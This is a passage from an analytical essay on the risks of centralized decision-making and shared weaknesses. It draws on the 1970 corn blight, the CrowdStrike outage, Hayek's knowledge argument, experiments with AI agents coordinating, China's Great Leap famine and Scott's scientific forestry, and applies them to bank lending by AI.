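Bauer estimates that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of roughly 15 per cent, though drought caused part of it. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, also gives 15 per cent and puts the cost at $1 billion, unadjusted for inflation. Shike gives a much higher figure of 25 per cent. Losses were very uneven, and some southern states lost more than half their corn.

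Recovery was possible because breeders still had normal cytoplasm in other lines and seed companies knew how to pull tassels. The companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Even so, by spring 1971 they had enough new resistant seed for only about 23 per cent of the crop, according to Webgrower. Shike, who also counts partly resistant seed, puts the supply at about half. Companies sent much of the susceptible seed to drier and cooler states, and sold mixtures of resistant and susceptible seed in the Midwest.

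Bauer nevertheless calls weather, rather than seed, the most important single factor in the 1971 crop, because a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, but it was more expensive because workers had to pull tassels again. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the replacement hybrids also performed worse than the old ones.

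Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, reject the usual view that breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake. They regard the epidemic as an unlucky and unusual result of a useful technology, and credit public research with ending it quickly. They have a fair point that the epidemic was hard to foresee, since Worf's evidence concerned another fungus and Hooker's tests could not reveal a weakness to a strain they did not include. But bad luck explains only why race T appeared, not why more than four-fifths of the crop shared a weakness to it. The industry could know that it relied on one cytoplasm for nearly the whole crop without predicting which disease would arrive.

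### Seventy-eight minutes

The faulty cybersecurity update of July 2024 was a software failure of the same kind. CrowdStrike had sent customers' Windows computers a file intended to help detect new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) traces the resulting crashes mainly to the file calling for 21 inputs when the program reading it had only 20. The program tried to read memory that it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation software should have caught the problem, but it also had a bug.

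The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had reached millions of machines, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

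Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices were affected, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. Market share can therefore be a poor guide to the harm a system can do, because a small share may include most of the computers at an airport. Spare machines were no help if they ran the same software. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. For this fault, a hospital with 500 identical Windows machines had an effective number of one, and adding a single Mac would have raised it to two.

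### How far the comparison with crops goes

The blight shows the danger of a shared weakness, which diversity doesn't always remove. The National Academies stress that a uniform crop is not necessarily susceptible, and that very different plants can be vulnerable if they share one fatal trait. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, yet a fungus destroyed nearly all of them. Separately built credit models likewise share a weakness if they learn from the same misleading records.

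Crop disease is more like fraud than like a mistaken rule about winter income, which does not evolve or spread from bank to bank. A fungus spreads and evolves, and a vast uniform crop favors any mutant that can attack it. Similarly, a swindler who finds a gap in a widely used model can exploit it wherever the model is running.

Organizations can also replace an algorithm much faster than farmers can replace a crop. Seed companies needed two growing seasons, while a bank that has kept last month's model can return to it in an afternoon. This speed is an advantage for centralized AI, but only once somebody has noticed the fault. Wrongful loan refusals are hard to see, unlike blighted corn in a field, so a lending model could be wrong for years before anyone fixes it.

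The strongest argument for uniformity is that it usually produces better results. The National Academies attribute about half of the yield gains in four major US crops over 30 to 50 years to better varieties. Breeders get those varieties largely by crossing the best existing lines, which makes crops more alike. Suppose a uniform variety yields 10 per cent more than a mixture but loses 15 per cent of its harvest to disease once every ten years. Over the decade it produces 1,083 tonnes for every 1,000 from the mixture. Even if disease destroyed the entire crop in the tenth year, the uniform variety would still produce 990 tonnes, only 1 per cent less than the mixture.

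That arithmetic works for a country with large grain reserves. The United States had corn left over from earlier years, and Doyle judged that its reserves could probably have absorbed two very bad seasons. The biologist Garrison Wilkes pointed out that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. Likewise, an AI system that makes fewer mistakes on average may be worth using, provided that people can get through the year in which it fails.

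An industry can grow uniform crops and still keep alternatives in reserve. In the early 1980s Duvick argued that the US corn industry protected itself by replacing varieties often, watching for new diseases, keeping many advanced lines in reserve, and being able to bring in breeding material quickly from anywhere in the world. Most breeders surveyed (64 per cent) doubted that genetic vulnerability was a serious concern for corn. Other researchers were less sure, because many hybrids sold under different names came from a few closely related lines.

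Individual farmers had little reason to plant more diverse varieties at their own expense. In 1977 a researcher named Adams compared 36 traits of bean varieties, combined the results with the acreage of each, and concluded that pinto beans faced the highest risk of an epidemic of any dry bean. Most pinto farmers kept planting the vulnerable varieties. In 1981 and 1982, rust cut yields by 25 to 50 per cent in Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk. Several years later, after another, lighter epidemic, susceptible varieties still covered 40 per cent of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

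## Can a central AI know what people on the spot know?

The formulas for independent judges assume that all the judges look at the same case and that some misread it. But a lending officer in a fishing town may also know things that nobody at head office has seen written down. If a central AI system could learn those things, a bank would lose much less by dismissing its officers. Economists argued for decades over a larger version of this question, whether one authority could run a whole economy.

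### Mises, Lange and Lerner

In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate by arguing that a state that owned all the factories, mines and machines could not work out how best to use them. Suppose engineers can build a bridge from either steel or concrete. The better choice depends on what else people could make with the steel. In a market, the price of steel reflects what other buyers would pay for it. If the state owns every steel mill and every factory that uses steel, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no market price. Mises scorned socialist writers who ignored this problem.

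Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, the board announces a price for steel and factories decide how much to use. The board raises the price if steel runs short and lowers it if steel piles up, so a shortage or surplus would show planners that a price was wrong. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, and expected an electronic computer to solve the necessary equations in under half a second.

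### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such equations start from information that no planner has. Someone with a complete list of people's wants, the available resources and the ways of using them would face only a problem of logic. But this information is scattered among many people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory.

Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might be the best holder of scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle or that somebody's skill could be better used elsewhere. He thought almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has.

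Local knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". A central board that had to collect everyone's reports before issuing orders would often act too late.

Statistics also leave out much of what people on the spot know. To add things up, a statistician has to treat items as identical even though they differ in place or quality, and that difference may be what matters. A bank's national table of customers with no income in January counts a boat owner whose work is seasonal together with a shopkeeper whose business is failing.

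Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek did not think the adjustment was perfect, and he noted that prices convey this information less well as they become more rigid.

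Some useful knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Hayek's 1945 essay only touches on this, but the Cosmos Institute essay credits him with the stronger claim that competition creates much of the knowledge an economy needs. Its example is the Sony Walkman, a tape player that could not record. Sony's market research found no demand for such a product, but Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because they could see and try it, so no earlier survey could have measured the demand.

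Lending has the same difficulty, because boat owners who are refused loans leave no repayment record for head office to collect. A central system could produce the missing evidence through exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them, at the expense of immediate results. Here, that would mean someone at head office having to approve loans that the model predicts will lose money.

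### Computing power, tacit knowledge and honest reports

Megger (2025) reports in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems* that modern supporters of planning often blame its past failures on a lack of computing power. Computing power is no longer a problem for some of the mathematics. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) describes a program that balanced the inputs and outputs of 2,600 imaginary industries in less than a hundredth of a second. A real plan would also need constant forecasts and revisions, but Fernández Salguero concludes that computation is not the main obstacle.

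This answers Lange's critics only if arithmetic was their main complaint. Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024) explains that economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek insist the difficulty is "epistemological", meaning that it concerns what planners can know. Phelan and Wenzel's *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* (2023) considers planners with no limits on the amount, speed or variety of their data, and concludes that they would still fail because markets do more than gather scattered information. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* makes a similar point by separating computation from calculation. Calculation in Mises's sense needs prices that people form by trading things they own, and a faster computer doesn't create those trades.

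#### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates it with a bank manager whose customer, a local business owner, wants more time to repay a loan. The manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since their earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if head office asked for them.

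Machine learning weakens this argument, because a model can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. Polanyi wrote that no amount of theory about the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now have much of that skill. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes this but replies that driving is a narrow task compared with understanding people. That reply is risky because, as a reader commented on the Cosmos Institute site, predictions that AI does one thing well but falters at another have fared poorly over the past decade.

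The essay's argument about records is better. Before a model can learn from the manager's meetings, someone has to decide what to record. The bank may keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan but no record of the handshake, and a model cannot learn from a cue that nobody recorded, however capable it is.

People asked to write down what they know may leave out important facts because they don't realize those facts matter. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives the example of a software developer who knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. The developer thinks of this as a choice about speed and cost. A manager may know what the company has promised users about privacy, but not that the store exists. Telling the developer to report anything with ethical implications doesn't help, because the developer would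 need to know about the promises to see that there is something to report. An officer in a fishing town might likewise never mention that boats earn nothing in winter, because everyone there knows it.

However, tacit knowledge does not always protect against error. An officer who distrusts an applicant but cannot explain why may have noticed a real warning sign, or may be reacting to an accent. Neither the applicant nor an auditor can easily tell which.

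#### A reason to exaggerate

People may also misreport things they could easily put into words. Suppose a bank's head office divides its lending funds among 100 equally needy branches in proportion to the need each reports. If one branch doubles its figure and the other 99 are honest, it gets about 1.98 times its fair share (2 / 1.01). A faster computer doesn't remove this incentive, though AI might make it cheaper to check the reports.

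To test honest reporting, the program that Fernández Salguero studied simulated 1,500 participants who exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 per cent, and penalized reports that differed too much from an audit. The audit caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations, and lying left participants worse off on average.

But in this test everyone lied at once. When a planner divides a fixed total in proportion to reports, the average share is the same whether everyone exaggerates or no one does, so the penalties were almost bound to make lying look unprofitable. A planner needs to know what one liar can gain among honest people. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the test did not examine this, and that the program's label for the rule, "VCG/Groves-style", is wrong. A true Groves mechanism uses payments to make each participant bear the effect of their report on everyone else.

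### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Much of the case against planning concerns whole economies without market prices. It does not rule out an economy that keeps prices but has far fewer people making decisions. The reader quoted above made the same objection to the Cosmos Institute essay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict roughly this kind of economy. They accept that Hayek's argument favours local control when knowledge cannot be passed to a central decision-maker, and ask what happens if AI makes that possible.

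Their model begins with two local managers and a headquarters. In one of their examples, a café chain, either the managers or headquarters could own the shops and ovens. Before any money comes in, each party decides how much effort to make. A manager might study the neighbourhood's tastes, for instance, but no contract can fully specify how well to do that. Afterwards the parties divide the proceeds according to what each contributed. Managers who own their shops have more reason to make the effort, because they could still earn something if talks with headquarters broke down.

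Two numbers describe the business:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the shops together. If λ is 1.5, the effort is worth 50 per cent more. The model assumes that λ is never below 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory that credits each party with what their arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the three could arrive. In half of these orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and can earn something only by owning a shop. In one-sixth, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, the manager arrives last, and it makes no difference who owns what.

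#### When coordination is worth more than autonomy

If headquarters owns both shops, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If the managers own them, it is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive under central ownership, so this condition guarantees that central ownership produces more in total, which is the first proposition. If α is 0.2, the condition requires coordination to make effort at least 60 per cent more valuable. Central ownership can sometimes produce more even when λ is too low to meet the condition.

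#### When knowledge cannot travel

The second proposition covers Hayek's case, in which a shop can produce nothing without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a second shop unless the second manager is there too, so its incentive is the same whoever owns the shops. The managers work harder if they own them, so local ownership is better however large λ would otherwise be.

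Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is making more of this knowledge transferable. It can turn old paper records into searchable data, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and find patterns no person could have listed. Once headquarters can acquire the local knowledge along with the shop, the first proposition applies again.

#### When headquarters can handle more shops

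The third proposition adds a limit on attention. There are now *N* shops, and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Joint work between headquarters and a single manager has a weight of (*N* − 1) / 2(*N* + 1) in the division of proceeds, and a manager's work alone still has a weight of one half. Under central ownership, each of the *K* shops that headquarters can handle contributes λ times the first weight, and the others contribute nothing. Under local ownership, all *N* shops contribute the first weight plus α/2. If the shops are alike, central ownership is sure to win when

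λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a chain of 100 shops, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters becomes able to handle more of them:

| Shops headquarters can handle | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If headquarters can handle only 20 shops, central ownership is better only when coordination makes effort six times as valuable, which seems implausible for cafés. If it can handle all 100, coordination needs to make effort just over 20 per cent more valuable. By increasing the number of shops headquarters can handle, AI could therefore favour central ownership even if the benefits of coordination stayed the same. But the paper does not measure λ or α for any real business, so the model predicts the direction of this effect but not its size.

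#### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge may be hard to record, and models trained on past data can fail on rare cases, which come in many kinds. The fishing town would be a rare case if few of the bank's customers owned boats. Distance can also keep decisions local, even in an economy run entirely by AI. A signal takes minutes to travel to Mars and back, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. Laws may also break up large firms or require a licensed professional, and people may want a human judge.

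AI could also make local control practical where it was not before, by putting headquarters' expertise on every manager's phone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to work better where shops depend heavily on one another, and they expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They acknowledge that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, when a central rule is most likely to be out of date.

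### A headquarters that is never wrong

In the model, headquarters can fail to process information about a shop, but it cannot study the shop and then give it a harmful instruction, because λ is never below 1. The parties also have no chance to notice a mistake and reverse it, because they choose owners, make their efforts and divide the proceeds only once. Local managers never make harmful decisions either, so leaving out such decisions does not obviously favour one side.

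Suppose headquarters can handle all 100 shops, α is 0.2, and λ is 1.5 where its instructions are right. Where they are wrong, they reduce the value of effort to 0.4 of what it would have been. If headquarters is wrong about 10 per cent of shops, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1.2. If it is wrong about 30 per cent, the average falls to 1.17 and the guarantee no longer holds. With these numbers, the guarantee holds only if headquarters is wrong about no more than roughly a quarter of shops.

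Now suppose that managers can recognize a harmful instruction and ignore it, so that their effort keeps its ordinary value of 1. With 30 per cent of instructions wrong, the average value of their effort rises to 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.35. A firm can have most of the benefits of central coordination and still gain a good deal by letting managers refuse harmful instructions.

Managers have to know their neighbourhood to judge when to refuse an instruction from the central AI. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, managers who do not own their shops have less reason to learn local tastes. Central ownership may therefore work well at first, while managers still know enough to catch the AI's mistakes, and become riskier as they stop learning.

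In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different objection, that a planner with perfect information might still use it to do harm. His example is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which he attributes to Stalin's aims rather than to miscalculation. In such a case, better information makes the central authority more effective but no more willing to change course.

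Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed if much of humanity gets its information from the same AI model. Hayek's argument for the person on the spot assumes that this person knows something others don't. If 200 shopkeepers all ask one model what to stock, they may no longer bring 200 separate judgements to the market, even though each still owns a shop. Acemoglu concludes that people who share Hayek's preference for decentralization may now have to support regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

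### A simulated planner that saw too much

The 2026 planning program compared a central planner with two kinds of simulated market. Each simulated economy had 150 industries, 140 firms and ten regions. A formula combined shortages, inequality, corruption, pollution and other harms into one loss score. Across ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with stronger hedging and smoother price changes. The planner also had the lowest loss in every one of another hundred simulated economies.

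Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning works better, because the program gave the planner far more information. The planner received consumer demand figures with an average error of only about 3 per cent, each industry's production capacity, and a regional average of the "hidden" local information. It also had a table of how much each industry needed from every other, which the simulated firms did not use. Hayek complained in 1945 that economists who start from complete information "assume the problem away", and the program came close to doing that.

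The market had other handicaps. The program assigned firms to industries at random, and in a typical run 61 of the 150 industries (41 per cent) had no firm. No new firms could enter, though shortages and high prices would encourage them to in a real market. The planner also had a rule to supply essential goods first, which the markets lacked, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. According to its title, the paper tests "polycentric" planning, in which several centres share authority, but the regions in the program made no decisions.

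### One AI agent for everyone

Experiments with AI agents test central coordination more directly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, people shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

The single coordinator did better in all four settings. In the group orders and bookings, it honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did. The results for two of Anthropic's models in the other settings were as follows, with teams whose agents could send one another messages:

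| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts in one call: patients successfully rebooked | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: patients successfully rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

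In the clinic, an agent had to fit in an urgent patient by moving someone with a routine appointment, then rebook that person. With Sonnet 5 and two of OpenAI's models, the team did nearly as well as the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but fell much further behind when the facts arrived in pieces. This result supports the case for bringing dispersed information together.

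But teams often failed for reasons other than missing information. In 57 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact. It often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents.

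Better rules closed much, and sometimes all, of the gap. With clear booking instructions, the success rate of Opus 5's teams in the clinic task rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent, though a coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading the others' messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73 per cent succeeded when the software blocked the purchase until the agent had read those messages.

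The computing task is a small version of the problem Hayek described, since people were competing for a scarce resource and each knew best what their own work was worth. However, the agents had no prices. They could message one another, cancel their own jobs and even stop other people's, but they could not bid for computing time. The result therefore counts against leaving separate agents to coordinate by conversation, which is not what Hayek recommended. The coordinator also had every user's request in writing from the start, an advantage that a bank's head office would rarely have.

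## What happened when states planned from the centre?

Twentieth-century planners got most of their information from subordinates who had reasons to distort it. The worst consequences came in China, where the Great Leap Forward led to the deadliest famine in history. Officials in the starving provinces knew what was happening long before the central government acted.

### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China within a few years. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, the government merged farms into communes of about 5,500 households, fed people in communal kitchens and had farmers smelt steel in backyard furnaces. It had already banned private trade in grain. Under a system called procurement, officials collected part of each harvest for the cities, for export and for storage.

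Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, a report from Guangdong put one rice yield at about 450 tonnes per hectare, far more than any rice field has ever produced. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compared the 1958 reports of 22 provinces with their actual harvests and found that all 22 had exaggerated. Jilin's figure was 13 per cent too high, Sichuan's was double the actual harvest, and Shandong's was about four times the actual harvest.

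China's leaders knew that the harvest reports were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, made what he thought was a generous allowance for exaggeration and told Mao to expect 425 million tonnes of grain, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Believing that China had a surplus, the government cut the area sown with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959. It also exported more grain that year than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s, while output fell by about 15 per cent.

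Officials had already seen people punished for objecting. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, the Communist Party had branded half a million or more people as "rightists", which ruined their careers and sent many to labour camps. In July 1959, at a Party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai gave Mao a private and very respectful letter about exaggeration and waste. Mao took it as an attack and made the other leaders choose between him and Peng. Peng spent the rest of the Great Leap under house arrest. A participant recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that Peng and his allies warned of looming famine, though Fan and colleagues point out that the letter itself did not mention famine. Even a warning about false harvest figures came early enough that the government could have taken less grain that autumn.

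In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of this only in October 1960. He then sent senior colleagues around the country to investigate, and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

Estimates of the famine's total deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 10 million people died in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, even though villages had less grain left on average in 1961. Deaths fell because the government had started to import grain, lower procurement and send relief. The central government corrected its mistake effectively, but only after making it worse for two years.

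### Why the best farmland had the most deaths

China as a whole had not run out of food in 1959. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) studied 19 provinces that accounted for about 87 per cent of famine deaths. After procurement in 1959, villages there still had enough grain to provide, on average, about 2,330 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to survive. Some rural areas must therefore have had far less food than others.

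To find out which areas suffered most, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, because officials had falsified harvest figures. They fitted their formula to years outside the Great Leap. In ordinary years, growing more grain per person made no clear difference to a province's death rate, but during the famine, provinces that grew more per person had higher death rates. Ten per cent more grain per person went with roughly 1 per cent more deaths. They found a similar pattern in 511 counties, where they judged the famine's severity by how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990.

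The study blames the procurement rules. The government set each region's quota in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. Accurate harvest figures often took more than a year to arrive, so planners worked from harvests two or more years old. The study illustrates the effect with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. Planners expect a harvest 20 per cent below normal one year in five, and set fixed quotas to give all three places the same expected amount of food.

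| Tonnes of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, Region A grows the most food but is the only place without enough to eat. If planners had set the quotas after the harvest, they could have given each place 112 tonnes.

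Meng and colleagues found that death rates rose where harvests fell further below the level planners would have expected. They roughly estimate that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. Other causes, including the zeal of some provincial leaders, may explain the rest.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was rigid by nature. After floods in 1954, the government took less grain from Hubei and sent the province 450,000 tonnes. Procurement generally rose and fell with harvests from 1954 to 1962, except in 1959 and 1960, which suggests that quotas could adjust when Beijing had accurate information. They also compared what provincial and central officials knew by looking at where each sent grain. Provincial leaders could sell some of the procured grain back to villages, and by 1959 they were selling more back where the famine was worse. Beijing's transfers did not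 favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

These explanations are compatible. Local leaders sometimes understated harvests to keep grain and sometimes overstated them to win promotion, so planners had good reason to set quotas that did not depend on the latest reports. But a quota set this way also stays the same when local leaders truthfully report that the harvest has failed.

Dissent and redundancy were the channels that failed in this disaster. Hayek's point that local knowledge is hard to collect explains little of it, because the most important facts were easy to put into words. Grain markets were closed, so no price could rise to reveal a shortage. The state controlled the newspapers, and provincial leaders controlled the statistical bureaus that might have checked their claims. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their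 leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

### Do elections and a free press prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy", as quoted in *Democracies and Famines* (2016). In Sen's account, a free press warns of the famine, opposition politicians attack the government for doing nothing, and ministers act because they could lose the next election. During the famine of 1959, China had no free press, no opposition politicians and no elections that ministers could lose.

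The main challenge is that some elected governments have presided over widely known famines. Critics cite Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Some scholars think India's government did little for Bihar, despite wide publicity, because the victims were relatively few and had little political influence. Malawi's government had almost no room to change its economic policy. In both cases, the people who learned of the famine lacked either the will or the means to act.

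In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compared famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression. Most famines, and especially the largest, happened where expression was restricted. Nearly all famines in freer countries killed fewer than 100,000 people, though southern Sudan's in 1988 was an exception. This is good evidence for a weaker version of Sen's claim, that openness makes enormous famines unlikely. It is less clear how much openness itself helps, since war and state collapse can cause both famine and censorship. Countries can also avoid famine without democracy, as Kenya had since independence, according to Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005).

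Sen recognized that elections and newspapers do much less about chronic hunger than about famine, because chronic hunger kills people steadily and rarely makes the front page. Wrongful loan refusals are also too scattered to make headlines.

### Soviet targets

For decades, Soviet planning distorted information in more ordinary ways. Central planners could not handle detailed orders for every product, so they gave factories aggregate targets, according to the P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*. In a popular anecdote, nail factories made tiny nails when their target was set by number and enormous ones when it was set by weight.

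Suppose a factory's machines can make a million nails a month of any size. Nails of 20 grams each would weigh 20 tonnes, and nails of 2 grams only 2 tonnes. A manager with a target of 15 tonnes has to make mostly large nails, even if local builders need small ones. Targets in other units also created bad incentives. A target in roubles rewarded using expensive materials, and a transport target in tonne-kilometres (weight multiplied by distance) rewarded hauling heavy goods a long way.

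Planners could not see from their reports that the nails were useless, because the factory really had produced 15 tonnes. The builders knew, but they usually had no other supplier, and the factory's success did not depend on pleasing them. Managers also used their local knowledge to protect themselves from the plan. They hid how much their factories could produce, since beating this year's target usually meant a higher one next year.

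Harrison (2011), in *Forging success*, finds that false accounting was apparently widespread in some branches of the Soviet economy between 1943 and 1962, and that it commonly involved a conspiracy. Requiring a second signature on the accounts does little to prevent fraud when both signers are involved. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* made an independent estimate, using physical quantities of sample goods instead of official output values. It found that growth was substantially lower than the official figures and that industry seldom met its overall targets. This estimate was probably more reliable partly because the CIA's staff did not earn bonuses for Soviet output.

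### A forest that officials could read

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that governments often simplify the things they govern in order to manage them. He used the term "legibility" for how far a society has been simplified so that a central authority can read and manage it. His opening example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century.

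1. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so they thought of a forest as a quantity of saleable wood. Villagers also used it for grazing, fodder, fruit and medicines, but these did not appear in the accounts.
2. To measure the wood, survey teams walked through the forest with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail into every trunk. By counting the nails they had left, they knew how many trees of each size there were.
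3. Foresters worked out how much timber a standard tree of each size would yield, and used tables to turn the counts into a forecast of revenue.
4. Real forests were too varied to fit the tables well. Foresters therefore cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age.
5. The first crop grew very well, partly because it lived on soil that the old forest had built up. The second often did not. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, timber production could fall by 20 to 30 per cent, and storms and insects did more damage to trees that were all alike.
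6. Foresters then tried to replace what they had removed. They put up nest boxes for birds, and brought back ants and spiders.

Villagers felt the loss of their grazing at once, but they complained about things the state did not count. The damage to the soil took about a century to become clear, because a spruce plantation needs some 80 years to mature. However, the fall in production is measured against the first spruce crop, not the old mixed forest, so the policy may still have produced more timber than the old forest would have.

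### Four conditions for disaster

Scott thought the worst state-led disasters combined four conditions: a society that officials have made legible, a "high-modernist" faith that experts can redesign it scientifically, an authoritarian state willing to impose the design, and a civil society too weak to resist. AI systems clearly help make societies legible. Whether they also help create the other three conditions depends mainly on who uses them.

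People bring faith in redesign to AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that this didn't matter, because AI as capable as people would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary. This was one conversation, but it illustrates how trusting a forecast about AI can lead people to remove a safeguard before they have a replacement.

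AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation an authoritarian ruler needs, though it does not itself make a state authoritarian. Subordinates sometimes soften an order, as China's provincial officials did when they sold grain back to starving villages. A system that applied the grain quota exactly would not have done that, and automated welfare systems raise a similar worry today. The concern is greater for states than for banks, which have no comparable power to coerce.

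AI could strengthen or weaken civil society. Governments can use it to monitor critics cheaply, but critics can also use it to search public records and organize. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research on how dictators who suppress open protest destroy much of the data from which a model could learn to predict unrest.

### Central programmes that worked

Scott's critics object that he chose failures as his cases, so his book cannot show how often central schemes end in disaster. China's first Five Year Plan, which ran until 1957, arguably met all four of his conditions. Yet the economy grew by nearly 9 per cent a year, and life expectancy was 20 years higher in 1957 than in 1949, according to the Association for Asian Studies. The four conditions may make a disaster possible without making it likely in any given year.

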